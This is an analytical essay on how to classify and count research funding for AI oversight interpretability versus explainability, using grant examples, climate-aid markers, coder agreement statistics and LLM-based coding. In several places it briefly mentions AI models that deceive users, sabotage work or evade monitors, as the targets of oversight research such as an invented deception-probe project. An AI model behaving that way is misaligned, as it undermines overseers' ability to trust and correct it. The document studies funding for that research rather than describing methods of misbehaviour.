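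Their account gives a reason for treating some explainability research separately. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and a researcher develops a way to tell the applicant what she would have to change. She may be owed that explanation and may be able to use it to challenge the decision. But the researcher isn't necessarily trying to make the model behave better in future. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore argue that such work can be valuable without being aimed at reducing harm. They also accept that one project can serve several purposes and belong to more than one field.

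They then describe two ways in which researchers depart from the Safety Conception. One is to restrict the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. For example, Wikipedia's article on AI safety first mentions accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks. The other is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. That approach would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, as well as many proposals for regulation.

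Harding and Kirk-Giannini think both restrictions are mistakes. They argue that a good concept of AI safety should explain what the field's central research has in common and help to reduce harm, and that restricting the field to catastrophes does neither well. Most technical safety research uses present-day models, and the same cause can produce both ordinary and extreme harms. For example, language models can write both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data. If funders automatically favour work on catastrophes, they may overlook projects that would prevent more harm.

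This challenges the aim test, because the test covers only harm from *advanced* AI. Under the Safety Conception, Batmanghelich's project could count as safety research, since it is meant to make medical AI fairer and more reliable. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini are asking which research deserves priority and which experts governments should consult. Someone can add up spending on dangerous behaviour in advanced AI without believing that other harms matter less, just as someone can count cancer research without thinking heart disease is less important. Publishing the total as "spending on AI safety" without mentioning the restriction would be misleading.

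Harding and Kirk-Giannini also identify a practical problem. Two papers could report similar experiments on a present-day model, but only one might present them as relevant to future systems. Researchers who already believe that catastrophic risk is what matters will tend to be the ones who do this. A classifier who requires an explicit reference to future catastrophes would therefore be sorting grants partly by applicants' beliefs. It is better to require a specific dangerous behaviour, such as deception, without requiring a forecast of catastrophe.

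The people sorting grants may also fail to apply the definition they were given. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that guides their decisions. A team might adopt a written rule that covers all harms and then reject every project on bias because it doesn't "feel like" safety. The team can catch this by checking each grant it rejected against the wording of the rule.

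### Claim: will it show what causes a behaviour?

The claim test sorts a grant by what the project promises to demonstrate. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic interpretability research to engage with the model's internals, such as activations, neurons or learned weights, and to make causal claims. Causal claims require interventions, such as removing part of an activation or replacing the activation with one from another run.

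An ordinary probe meets only the first requirement. It becomes mechanistic when researchers test the direction it finds and use it to intervene on the model. Barez and colleagues similarly place concept-based methods in a "middle ground" because most examine internal representations without establishing what those representations do. These methods also become mechanistic when researchers steer along a concept's direction or remove the components associated with it. Barez and colleagues accept that CBMs could qualify as mechanistic, because people can change the concepts directly.

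This test favors better evidence, as the history of network dissection shows. Bau and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. It labels a unit with the concept that best matches the parts of images where the unit is most active. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that a match doesn't show whether the unit affects the network's decisions.

By 2020, Bau and colleagues had tested this by switching units off. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. When they removed the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", out of 512 in the layer, its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. These four units had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered that accuracy to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but average accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3%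 to 52.6%.

The removals are good evidence that the network relies on those units to recognise ski resorts. They are weaker evidence that the units represent exactly the concepts they are named after, because the names come from the matching. For the unit named "airplane", the overlap between the area where it was most active and the area that showed an aeroplane was only 9% of the two areas combined.

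Under the claim test, the 2020 study qualifies, while a study that only matched units to concepts would not. But a mechanistic study isn't necessarily meant for oversight. Barez and colleagues mention scientific curiosity as a reason to study mechanisms, along with the hope of learning something new from a model that has mastered chess or Go. Bau and colleagues used their findings to study how an attacker can make the network misclassify a ski resort as a bedroom, which is close to a safety application. They also built a painting program that lets people add trees or domes to a picture by activating the matching units of an image generator.

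CAMEL is an even clearer case. According to Gunning and Aha, it probes a system's internal representation for user-defined concepts, then runs experiments that systematically include or remove those concepts. This meets both of Barez and colleagues' requirements. The results go into a narrative that explains the system to its user, which is explainability.

The test also excludes work that is plainly for oversight, such as the invented project, which offers only detection. Barez and colleagues argue that when a probe flags deceptive reasoning, researchers still need interventions to check whether the alarm is false. Their argument supports funding causal work as well as detection, but it doesn't justify leaving detection out of the count.

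### Where the tests agree and where they part

The last column gives the label each grant receives under the procedure set out below.

| Grant | Works on internals? | Who sees the result | Aimed at harm from advanced AI? | Causal claim? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Yes | Researchers | In part | Not itself, but supports such research | General interpretability |
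| DARPA contract credited by Bau and colleagues | Yes | End users | No | Yes | Explainability |
| CAMEL | Yes | End users | No | Yes | Explainability |
| Boston University CAREER award | Yes | Clinicians and developers | No | Unclear | Explainability |
| NSF award 2538206 | Yes, by building concepts in | Probably clinicians | No | None stated | Explainability |
| Invented deception project | Yes | Developers or an automated monitor | Yes | No | Oversight interpretability |

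All six projects pass the method test, so it can't sort them. The claim test gives nearly the opposite of the right answer, since the two projects that clearly pass were for end users and the one project designed to catch a deceptive model fails. The audience and aim tests give the same result for most of the projects. They give different results for the Boston University award, where developers are among the readers but the harm in question is a wrong prediction by a medical model.

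The explainability label is most debatable for the two DARPA contracts, because one could argue that helping soldiers manage autonomous systems prevents harm from advanced AI. But the programme was meant to help people use these systems well, and its tests measured users' understanding, trust and performance. None of its stated goals concerned systems that hide what they are doing.

### A procedure for classifiers

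Aim should decide most cases, because it is what the two categories are about. The other tests are still useful for narrowing the field and for checking that a stated aim is more than a slogan. A classifier can take the questions in this order:

1. **Does the project study a model's internal representations, or build a model around readable ones?** If not, it can't be oversight interpretability, but it could still be explainability, so go to question 3.
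2. **Does it aim to use those internals to detect or correct a specific dangerous behaviour in advanced AI?** Examples are deceiving users, sabotaging work, evading monitors or helping someone to build a weapon. If so, label it oversight interpretability. Words such as "safe", "aligned" and "trustworthy" are not enough.
3. **Will it give users, affected people or regulators reasons for a system's outputs?** If so, label it explainability. A project that also met the condition in question 2 belongs to both categories.
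4. **If neither label applies, what result does the project promise?** An experiment that changes a dangerous behaviour by changing an activation suggests oversight. A study of whether doctors make better decisions suggests explainability.
5. **If the purpose is clear but fits neither category, label it general interpretability. If the purpose is unclear, look for more evidence.**

Anyone sorting grants needs a written definition of "advanced AI" before starting. One workable definition covers general-purpose models and the agents built from them, and excludes a network that only grades X-rays. A count based on the Safety Conception would replace question 2 with one about any harm from AI. The Boston University award would then probably count as both safety and explainability, and whoever published the total would have to state that it included such work.

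Question 2 comes before question 3 so that the word "developers" doesn't decide the classification. Debugging an ordinary image classifier is classified as general interpretability if only the developer will see the results. So is the National Deep Inference Fabric, whose purpose, according to its abstract, is to support many kinds of research. Some of that research will be for oversight, but how much is better judged from the projects that use the platform than from the grant that built it.

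### When the abstract is silent

The abstract imagined earlier for the chatbot probe, with its promise of transparency "in support of trust and safety", passes question 1 but contains no answers to the next three. Guessing those answers from the technique, for example by assuming that probes are for oversight and CBMs are for doctors, would repeat the method test, which can't separate these projects.

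The classifier should instead look at other documents in a fixed order, starting with the call or programme that the project applied to. The funder wrote it, so it doesn't depend on how one applicant described the work. A project would go to oversight interpretability if it was funded through a call limited to misaligned AI, and to explainability if it was funded through DARPA's 2017 programme, even if the abstract was the same. General programmes such as NSF's CAREER awards are much less informative.

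The project's website and any university announcement come next. These often contain details that the abstract leaves out, such as the two audiences in Boston University's account. But they are written for publicity, so a classifier should use them for facts about the plan and ignore general praise.

Papers that credit the grant are the evidence of last resort, because one paper may have many funders. Bau and colleagues thank the DARPA programme, two NSF grants, funders in Spain and Hong Kong, a joint MIT-IBM laboratory, and Nvidia, which donated hardware. One of the NSF grants was for "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations", which suggests a project to improve image recognition. If a classifier gave every grant the paper's label, a grant for capability research could be misclassified as explainability. Papers also appear years after the award, so recent grants would have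 less evidence than old ones.

If none of these documents makes the grant's purpose clear, the grant should be marked as unresolved. Counting such grants in the safety total by default would inflate it, and excluding them by default would shrink it. How to record them and whether to split a grant between labels are separate decisions.

### Don't stated aims just follow the money?

Applicants know what funders want to hear, so sorting grants by their stated aims might only measure fashion. In NSF's announcement of the National Deep Inference Fabric, for example, the grant's programme director said the platform would help researchers explore what keeps language models safe and secure, and connected this to the White House's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Someone who read only that statement would probably classify all $9 million as safety funding. President Trump revoked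 the order in January 2025, but the grant runs until April 2028.

Publicity can use the same words for almost any concept research. ACCESS's *AI Framework Makes Machine Learning Models Safer and Easier to Understand* reports on a concept bottleneck model (CBM) that Lily Weng and two graduate students at the University of California, San Diego, developed with computing time from an NSF programme. The headline fits both explainability and interpretability for AI oversight. But the problems the article describes, inaccurate concept explanations and information leakage, are reasons to improve explanations and don't involve a dangerous behaviour.

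The objection is right about adjectives, which don't commit an applicant to any work. It is weaker against a plan, because an applicant who promises to test probes on models that deceive their users has to obtain such models, and one who promises to measure doctors' diagnoses has to recruit doctors. Reviewers can ask about these commitments, and the funder can later check whether the team kept them. Whoever sorts the grant can therefore cross out every sentence about benefits and classify the project by what remains. The invented abstract still describes a deception detector after this edit. In the grant, "transparent, in support of trust and safety" becomes "transparent", which leaves its classification unresolved unless the call for proposals settles it.

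The same method can estimate how much fashion has affected a trend. Suppose classifiers sort 40 borderline grants from 2024 and another 40 from 2026. They label 8 of the earlier grants and 16 of the later ones as oversight interpretability when they read the full abstracts, but only 7 and 8 when the sentences about benefits are hidden. Most of the apparent growth would come from the way applicants described their work. Different people should classify the full and shortened abstracts, since anyone who had read the full version might remember the hidden sentences.

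When a funder makes research on deception a priority, some applicants will change their experiments as well as their wording. Their grants pay for research on deception, whatever the applicants' motives, so the count should include them.

Changes in wording can also hide relevant work. If "safety" falls out of favour with a government, applicants may describe the same probes as a contribution to reliability or national security. A classifier who searches for the word would record a decline, while one who looks for research on a specific behaviour, such as a model making statements that it represents as false, would still find the project.

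## How should borderline grants be recorded, and how far do they move the totals?

Even after careful sorting, some grants have two purposes and others have no clear purpose. Anyone who publishes a total has to decide how to record these grants, and in a small category that decision can more than double the total.

### One portfolio, several totals

Suppose, for illustration, that an agency spends $100 million on AI research. Of this, $3 million clearly goes to oversight interpretability, $7 million clearly goes to explainability, and $5 million is borderline. The other $85 million pays for unrelated work. The total for oversight interpretability could be anywhere from $3 million to $8 million, depending on how the borderline grants are counted.

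| Rule | Calculation | Share counted as oversight |
|---|---|---|
| One forced label, with every borderline grant going to explainability | 3 | 3% |
| A weight of one half for borderline grants | 3 + 0.5 × 5 | 5.5% |
| One forced label, with every borderline grant going to oversight | 3 + 5 | 8% |
| Several labels, with any oversight label counting in full | 3 + 5 | 8% |
| A separate borderline line, with a low and a high total | 3, or 3 + 5 | 3–8% |
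| One joint category for explainability and oversight | 3 + 5 + 7 | 15% |

The highest figure is five times the lowest, although both describe the same spending. More than half of that gap comes from the $7 million that everyone agrees is explainability. A reader who sees 3% in one report and 15% in another should check what each category includes before attributing the difference to borderline grants.

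### One label or several

If each grant gets one label, every dollar counts once and the categories add up to 100%. But the totals don't show whether the analyst was unsure about any of the labels.

Analysts for the Federation of American Scientists gave each grant a primary research direction, and added a secondary or tertiary one if the grant seemed to have several objectives. By primary label, trustworthy AI usually received 10–15% of the AI money each year. Its share over the five years was about 18% when they included every project with at least a partial focus on it, so secondary aims added roughly three to eight percentage points.

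This is useful evidence from real grants, but the 18% includes the full value of projects that were mainly about something else. It also covers trustworthy AI as a whole, so we can't use it to estimate how much money would move between explainability and oversight. The analysts published their label for each grant in the sample, so others can try a different rule.

Several labels per grant create a risk of double counting. If every borderline grant in the invented portfolio gets both labels, oversight receives $8 million and explainability $12 million. Adding them gives $20 million, but the agency spent only $15 million on the two together. The correct sum subtracts the overlap:

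combined total = oversight + explainability − grants with both labels = 8 + 12 − 5 = 15

NIH, the main US funder of medical research, reports its spending in overlapping categories. According to the notes to NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)*, the amounts don't add up to 100% because one project can appear in several categories. Each category includes the project's full cost for the year, according to an archived NIH page. This works well for finding out how much NIH spends on asthma, but adding the asthma and allergies totals would count any project in both categories twice.

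Two labels suit a grant that clearly has both purposes, but they are misleading when the purpose is unknown, because they imply that the project will help both audiences although it may help neither.

### Weights can mix relevance with value

Counting a fraction of a grant avoids an all-or-nothing decision, but the fraction could mean either how much of the work is about oversight (its relevance) or how much the work helps (its value).

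Leech, then a PhD student, kept these apart in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He compared academics in neighbouring fields with safety researchers connected to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI safety as a priority. He first estimated what share of academic AI work was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work on capabilities and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the share of capability work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. If C is 70%, S is 10%, CS is 10% and SL is 20%, the relevant share is 0.014 + 0.02, or 3.4%, which is 3,400 out of every 100,000 academics.

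Leech applied a discount for value only after that. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that a unit of this academic work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed explicitly at highly advanced AI, which would reduce the 3,400 academics to the equivalent of 680. He described this discount as very high.

Some readers thought the discount should be higher still. One of them, Buck, argued that alignment probably requires focused attention, so people trying to do something else will seldom help much with its core problems. Buck guessed that researchers connected to effective altruism did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implied a discount well above 80%. Leech agreed that value weights would be better than a headcount and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions that way.

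Such weights cause problems in a spending count. In the invented portfolio, discounting the borderline grants by 80% gives an oversight total of 4%, and discounting them by 95% gives 3.25%. Neither figure matches actual spending, and readers can't apply a different discount unless the analyst also publishes the original figures.

Experts also disagree widely about how valuable a grant is. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which different reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. It is better to count dollars by relevance and leave judgments about which grants helped most to a separate analysis.

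### What happened when donors weighted climate aid

Governments that give foreign aid have used graded labels for over two decades. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks donors to mark each project for several environmental aims, including adaptation to climate change. OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) defines the scores:

- **Principal (2):** the donor would not have funded the project without this objective.
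- **Significant (1):** the objective is explicit and shaped the project, but was not the main reason for it.
- **Not targeted (0):** the donor examined the project and found that it didn't target the objective in any significant way.
- **Blank:** nobody has assessed the project.

The scores, like the aim test for grants, depend on a project's stated purpose. For example, a plan to help clinics cope with diseases that climate change is making more common can count as adaptation only if it refers to climate change.

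The OECD calls these markers descriptive rather than quantitative, and each applies to a project's full value. But rich countries had promised large sums for climate action in poorer ones, and most used the markers to report how much they had paid. In the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024), 20 of the 30 donors that responded mainly used fixed percentages. All but Switzerland counted 100% of a project marked "principal". For projects marked "significant", most counted 30–50%, while Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia counted 100%.

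A $5 million project marked "significant" would therefore usually count as $1.5 million in Canada's report, $2.5 million in Germany's and $5 million in Poland's. Under the same three rules, oversight research would make up 4.5%, 5.5% or 8% of the invented portfolio.

Fixed percentages would still give an accurate total if they matched the average project. Officials asked for Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* how they had chosen theirs commonly said the figures were "a reasonable approximation" or in line with other donors. Donors that judge each project separately often use lower figures. In the OECD survey, the most common shares for "significant" projects were 22–23% at France's development agency and 10–20% in Finland. These donors fund different projects, so the comparison doesn't prove that 40% or 50% is too high, but it is a reason to doubt those figures.

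Critics also found problems with the labels themselves. In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) reread the descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation for 2012 and found no explicit adaptation aim in 66%. By their count, the adaptation total fell from $10.1 billion to $2.35 billion. They were much less likely to confirm a label of "significant" than one of "principal".

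However, Weikmans and colleagues coded each project only once, using only titles and short descriptions. Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022), in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, measured how much this could matter. They trained a program on those judgements and ran it on 46,280 projects from five large donors. It classified 75% of the projects as less relevant to adaptation than the donors had claimed. The figure fell to 32% (95% interval 20–48%) when Borst and colleagues adjusted the result to match experts who had read detailed project documents.

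The adjustment relies on only 117 projects, so the interval is wide. Still, it suggests that people who read only a summary reject many projects that better-informed experts would accept. Analysts who classify grants from abstracts may make the same mistake, in which case their low total would be an underestimate.

The program also performed worst on the middle label. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect classifier, was 94 for "not targeted", 87 for "principal" and 60 for "significant". Adding a middle category creates a second boundary to argue about, and borderline cases are still hard to classify.

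Following the rules also doesn't guarantee consistent labels. Development Initiatives describes a Danish audit in which reviewers disagreed with the marker on more than half of project commitments, although Denmark had followed the OECD's guidance. European auditors examined 24 projects from Horizon 2020, an EU research programme, and found that nine had a weaker link to climate action than claimed.

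Some officials defend the markers, telling Development Initiatives that judging every project separately would take far more work. The OECD's checks have probably made the markers more consistent. Separate judgements can also hide exaggeration. Japan, for example, said it judged projects separately but counted all its climate loans at 100%.

The UK's method avoids some of these problems by dividing a project into parts and marking each part yes or no. In a project on urban poverty in Bangladesh, two of the five parts counted as climate finance and, according to the budget, made up 48% of the money in 2022. A grant classifier could do the same if a work plan allocated, for example, 40% of the money to testing a deception probe and 60% to a user study. Without such a budget, a weight of one half is only a convention, and a single figure of 5.5% looks more precise than a range of 3–8% but contains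 no more information.

Unassessed projects also need their own line. According to another chapter of Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, aid not screened for climate aims fell from $37.4 billion in 2009 to $4.0 billion in 2021. Climate finance from aid budgets appeared to grow about fivefold between 2009 and 2022, but some of that growth may have come from donors screening projects they had not screened before.

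### How often do two coders agree?

Two coders can agree about most grants and still disagree about most of the ones that at least one of them counts as oversight. Suppose they read the same 100 abstracts and decide whether each grant is for oversight. Both say yes to 8 and no to 80. They disagree on the other 12, with each coder saying yes to 6 that the other rejects.

They agree on 88% of the grants, which sounds good. But each coder said no 86 times, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

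κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder says yes to 14% of the grants and no to 86%. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.14 × 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.86 = 76% of the grants. They actually agree on 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data* uses a common scale that labels 0.41–0.60 "moderate".

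Kappa doesn't measure how far disagreement moves the total. In this example, both coders count 14 grants as oversight, because their disagreements cancel out. If the first coder instead said yes to all 12 disputed grants and the second said no, kappa would hardly change, at 0.52, but the first coder would count 20 oversight grants and the second would count 8. Analysts should therefore publish each coder's total as well as kappa.

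Coders may also disagree about what counts as AI research, which would change the denominator. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), human coders agreed only 75% of the time on whether a method in an abstract was AI. If the agency's AI portfolio were $80 million instead of $100 million, its $3 million of clear oversight research would be 3.75% of the total instead of 3%. If the portfolio were $120 million, the share would be 2.5%.

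### How much can a sample of 100 grants show?

If analysts read only a sample of grants, their estimate is uncertain even when every label is correct. Suppose 2 grants in a random sample of 100 are for oversight interpretability. The best estimate is 2%, but a different sample might have contained none or five. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.5% to 7%. The simpler textbook formula works badly for such rare cases, and here it gives a lower limit below zero. If the sample has 10 such grants out of 500, the estimate is still 2%, but the Wilson interval narrows to about 1.1–3.6%.

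The Federation's analysts read 100 grants for each year and found no substantial growth in interpretability's share. With so few relevant grants a year, they could not have reliably detected a doubling in funding.

Dollar totals are even less certain because grants vary in size. If a sample contained the $9 million National Deep Inference Fabric award and 99 grants of $500,000 each, that award would make up about 15% of the money. Analysts can reduce this uncertainty by reading all of the largest grants and sampling only the rest.

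The interval from sampling is separate from the range between the low and high totals. A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't determine what a borderline grant is for.

### Language models as coders

Reading every grant removes sampling error, and language models make this practical. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to screen 58,746 projects and classified 15.9% of them as AI research.

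How well models agree with people depends on the task. Coute, Toy and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research*, asked GPT-4o mini whether grants concerned blood clots in the veins. On 163 grants, two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.95 with each other, but a similar measure covering both reviewers and the model was only 0.71. Coders in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) had the harder task of assigning each software engineering paper to one of 22 problems. The two humans had a kappa of 0.62 with each other, and the model's kappa with them was higher, at 0.64 to 0.80.

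Good agreement over all grants can hide mistakes on the mixed ones. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorted NSF education awards into theoretical, practical and balanced, using "balanced" for proposals that explicitly combined both aims. A model that codes borderline grants needs a similar middle label. Analysts should check that label separately, because the climate classifier was weak on its middle label.

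Having a second model check the labels is a poor substitute for a human check. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), models that classified instructions for coding agents agreed with each other at kappas of 0.67–0.80, but with human coders at only 0.46–0.52. Models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can make a wrong label look reliable.

A model can also summarise each project before a person labels it. Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues (2026), in *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts*, asked people and ChatGPT to describe the innovation in each grant. Human raters gave ChatGPT's descriptions 4.47 out of 5 for detail and people's descriptions 3.33. Longer descriptions tended to get higher ratings, though, and the raters didn't test whether the summaries led to better classifications.

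Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o mini, but no model can find a purpose in an abstract that doesn't mention one. It would be more useful to have newer models read the funding call and other documents for every unclear grant, which few human teams have time to do.

NIH (2025) explains that it moved categories from manual to automated coding partly because people interpret the standards differently. Automation makes labels more consistent, but a program can also make the same mistake thousands of times. Analysts can estimate the effect by having people label a random sample, and then correct the total much as Borst and colleagues did:

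corrected share = model's share × (proportion of the model's choices that people confirm) / (proportion of people's choices that the model finds)

If a model labels 8% of grants as oversight, people confirm 70% of those, and the model finds 90% of the grants that people would choose, the corrected share is 8% × 0.7 / 0.9, or about 6.2%.

### A short reporting standard

A published count should follow these rules:

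1. **State the scope.** Define oversight interpretability and AI research, and list the documents that coders read.
2. **Publish two totals.** The low total includes only clear cases, and the high total adds every borderline grant. A midpoint should never appear alone.
3. **Separate mixed grants from unclear ones.** A grant that clearly has both purposes belongs in the low total of each category. Subtract overlaps before adding categories together, and list unassessed grants separately.
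4. **Count full dollars.** Use a fraction only if a budget supports it, and keep judgements of value out of the total.
5. **Test the labels.** Have two people code a sample independently, then publish kappa and both coders' totals. If a model does the coding, compare it with people.
6. **Report sampling error separately.** It measures a different uncertainty from the gap between the low and high totals.
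7. **Publish the label for every grant.** If the rules change, apply the new ones to earlier years. NIH (2026) warned that some apparent falls in its 2025 spending came from a new method for reducing double counting and not from cuts.

For the invented agency, the entry would read: "Oversight interpretability: $3 million (3% of AI research), or $8 million (8%) with borderline grants. Explainability: $7 million (7%), or $12 million (12%) with the same borderline grants. Combined: $15 million (15%)."
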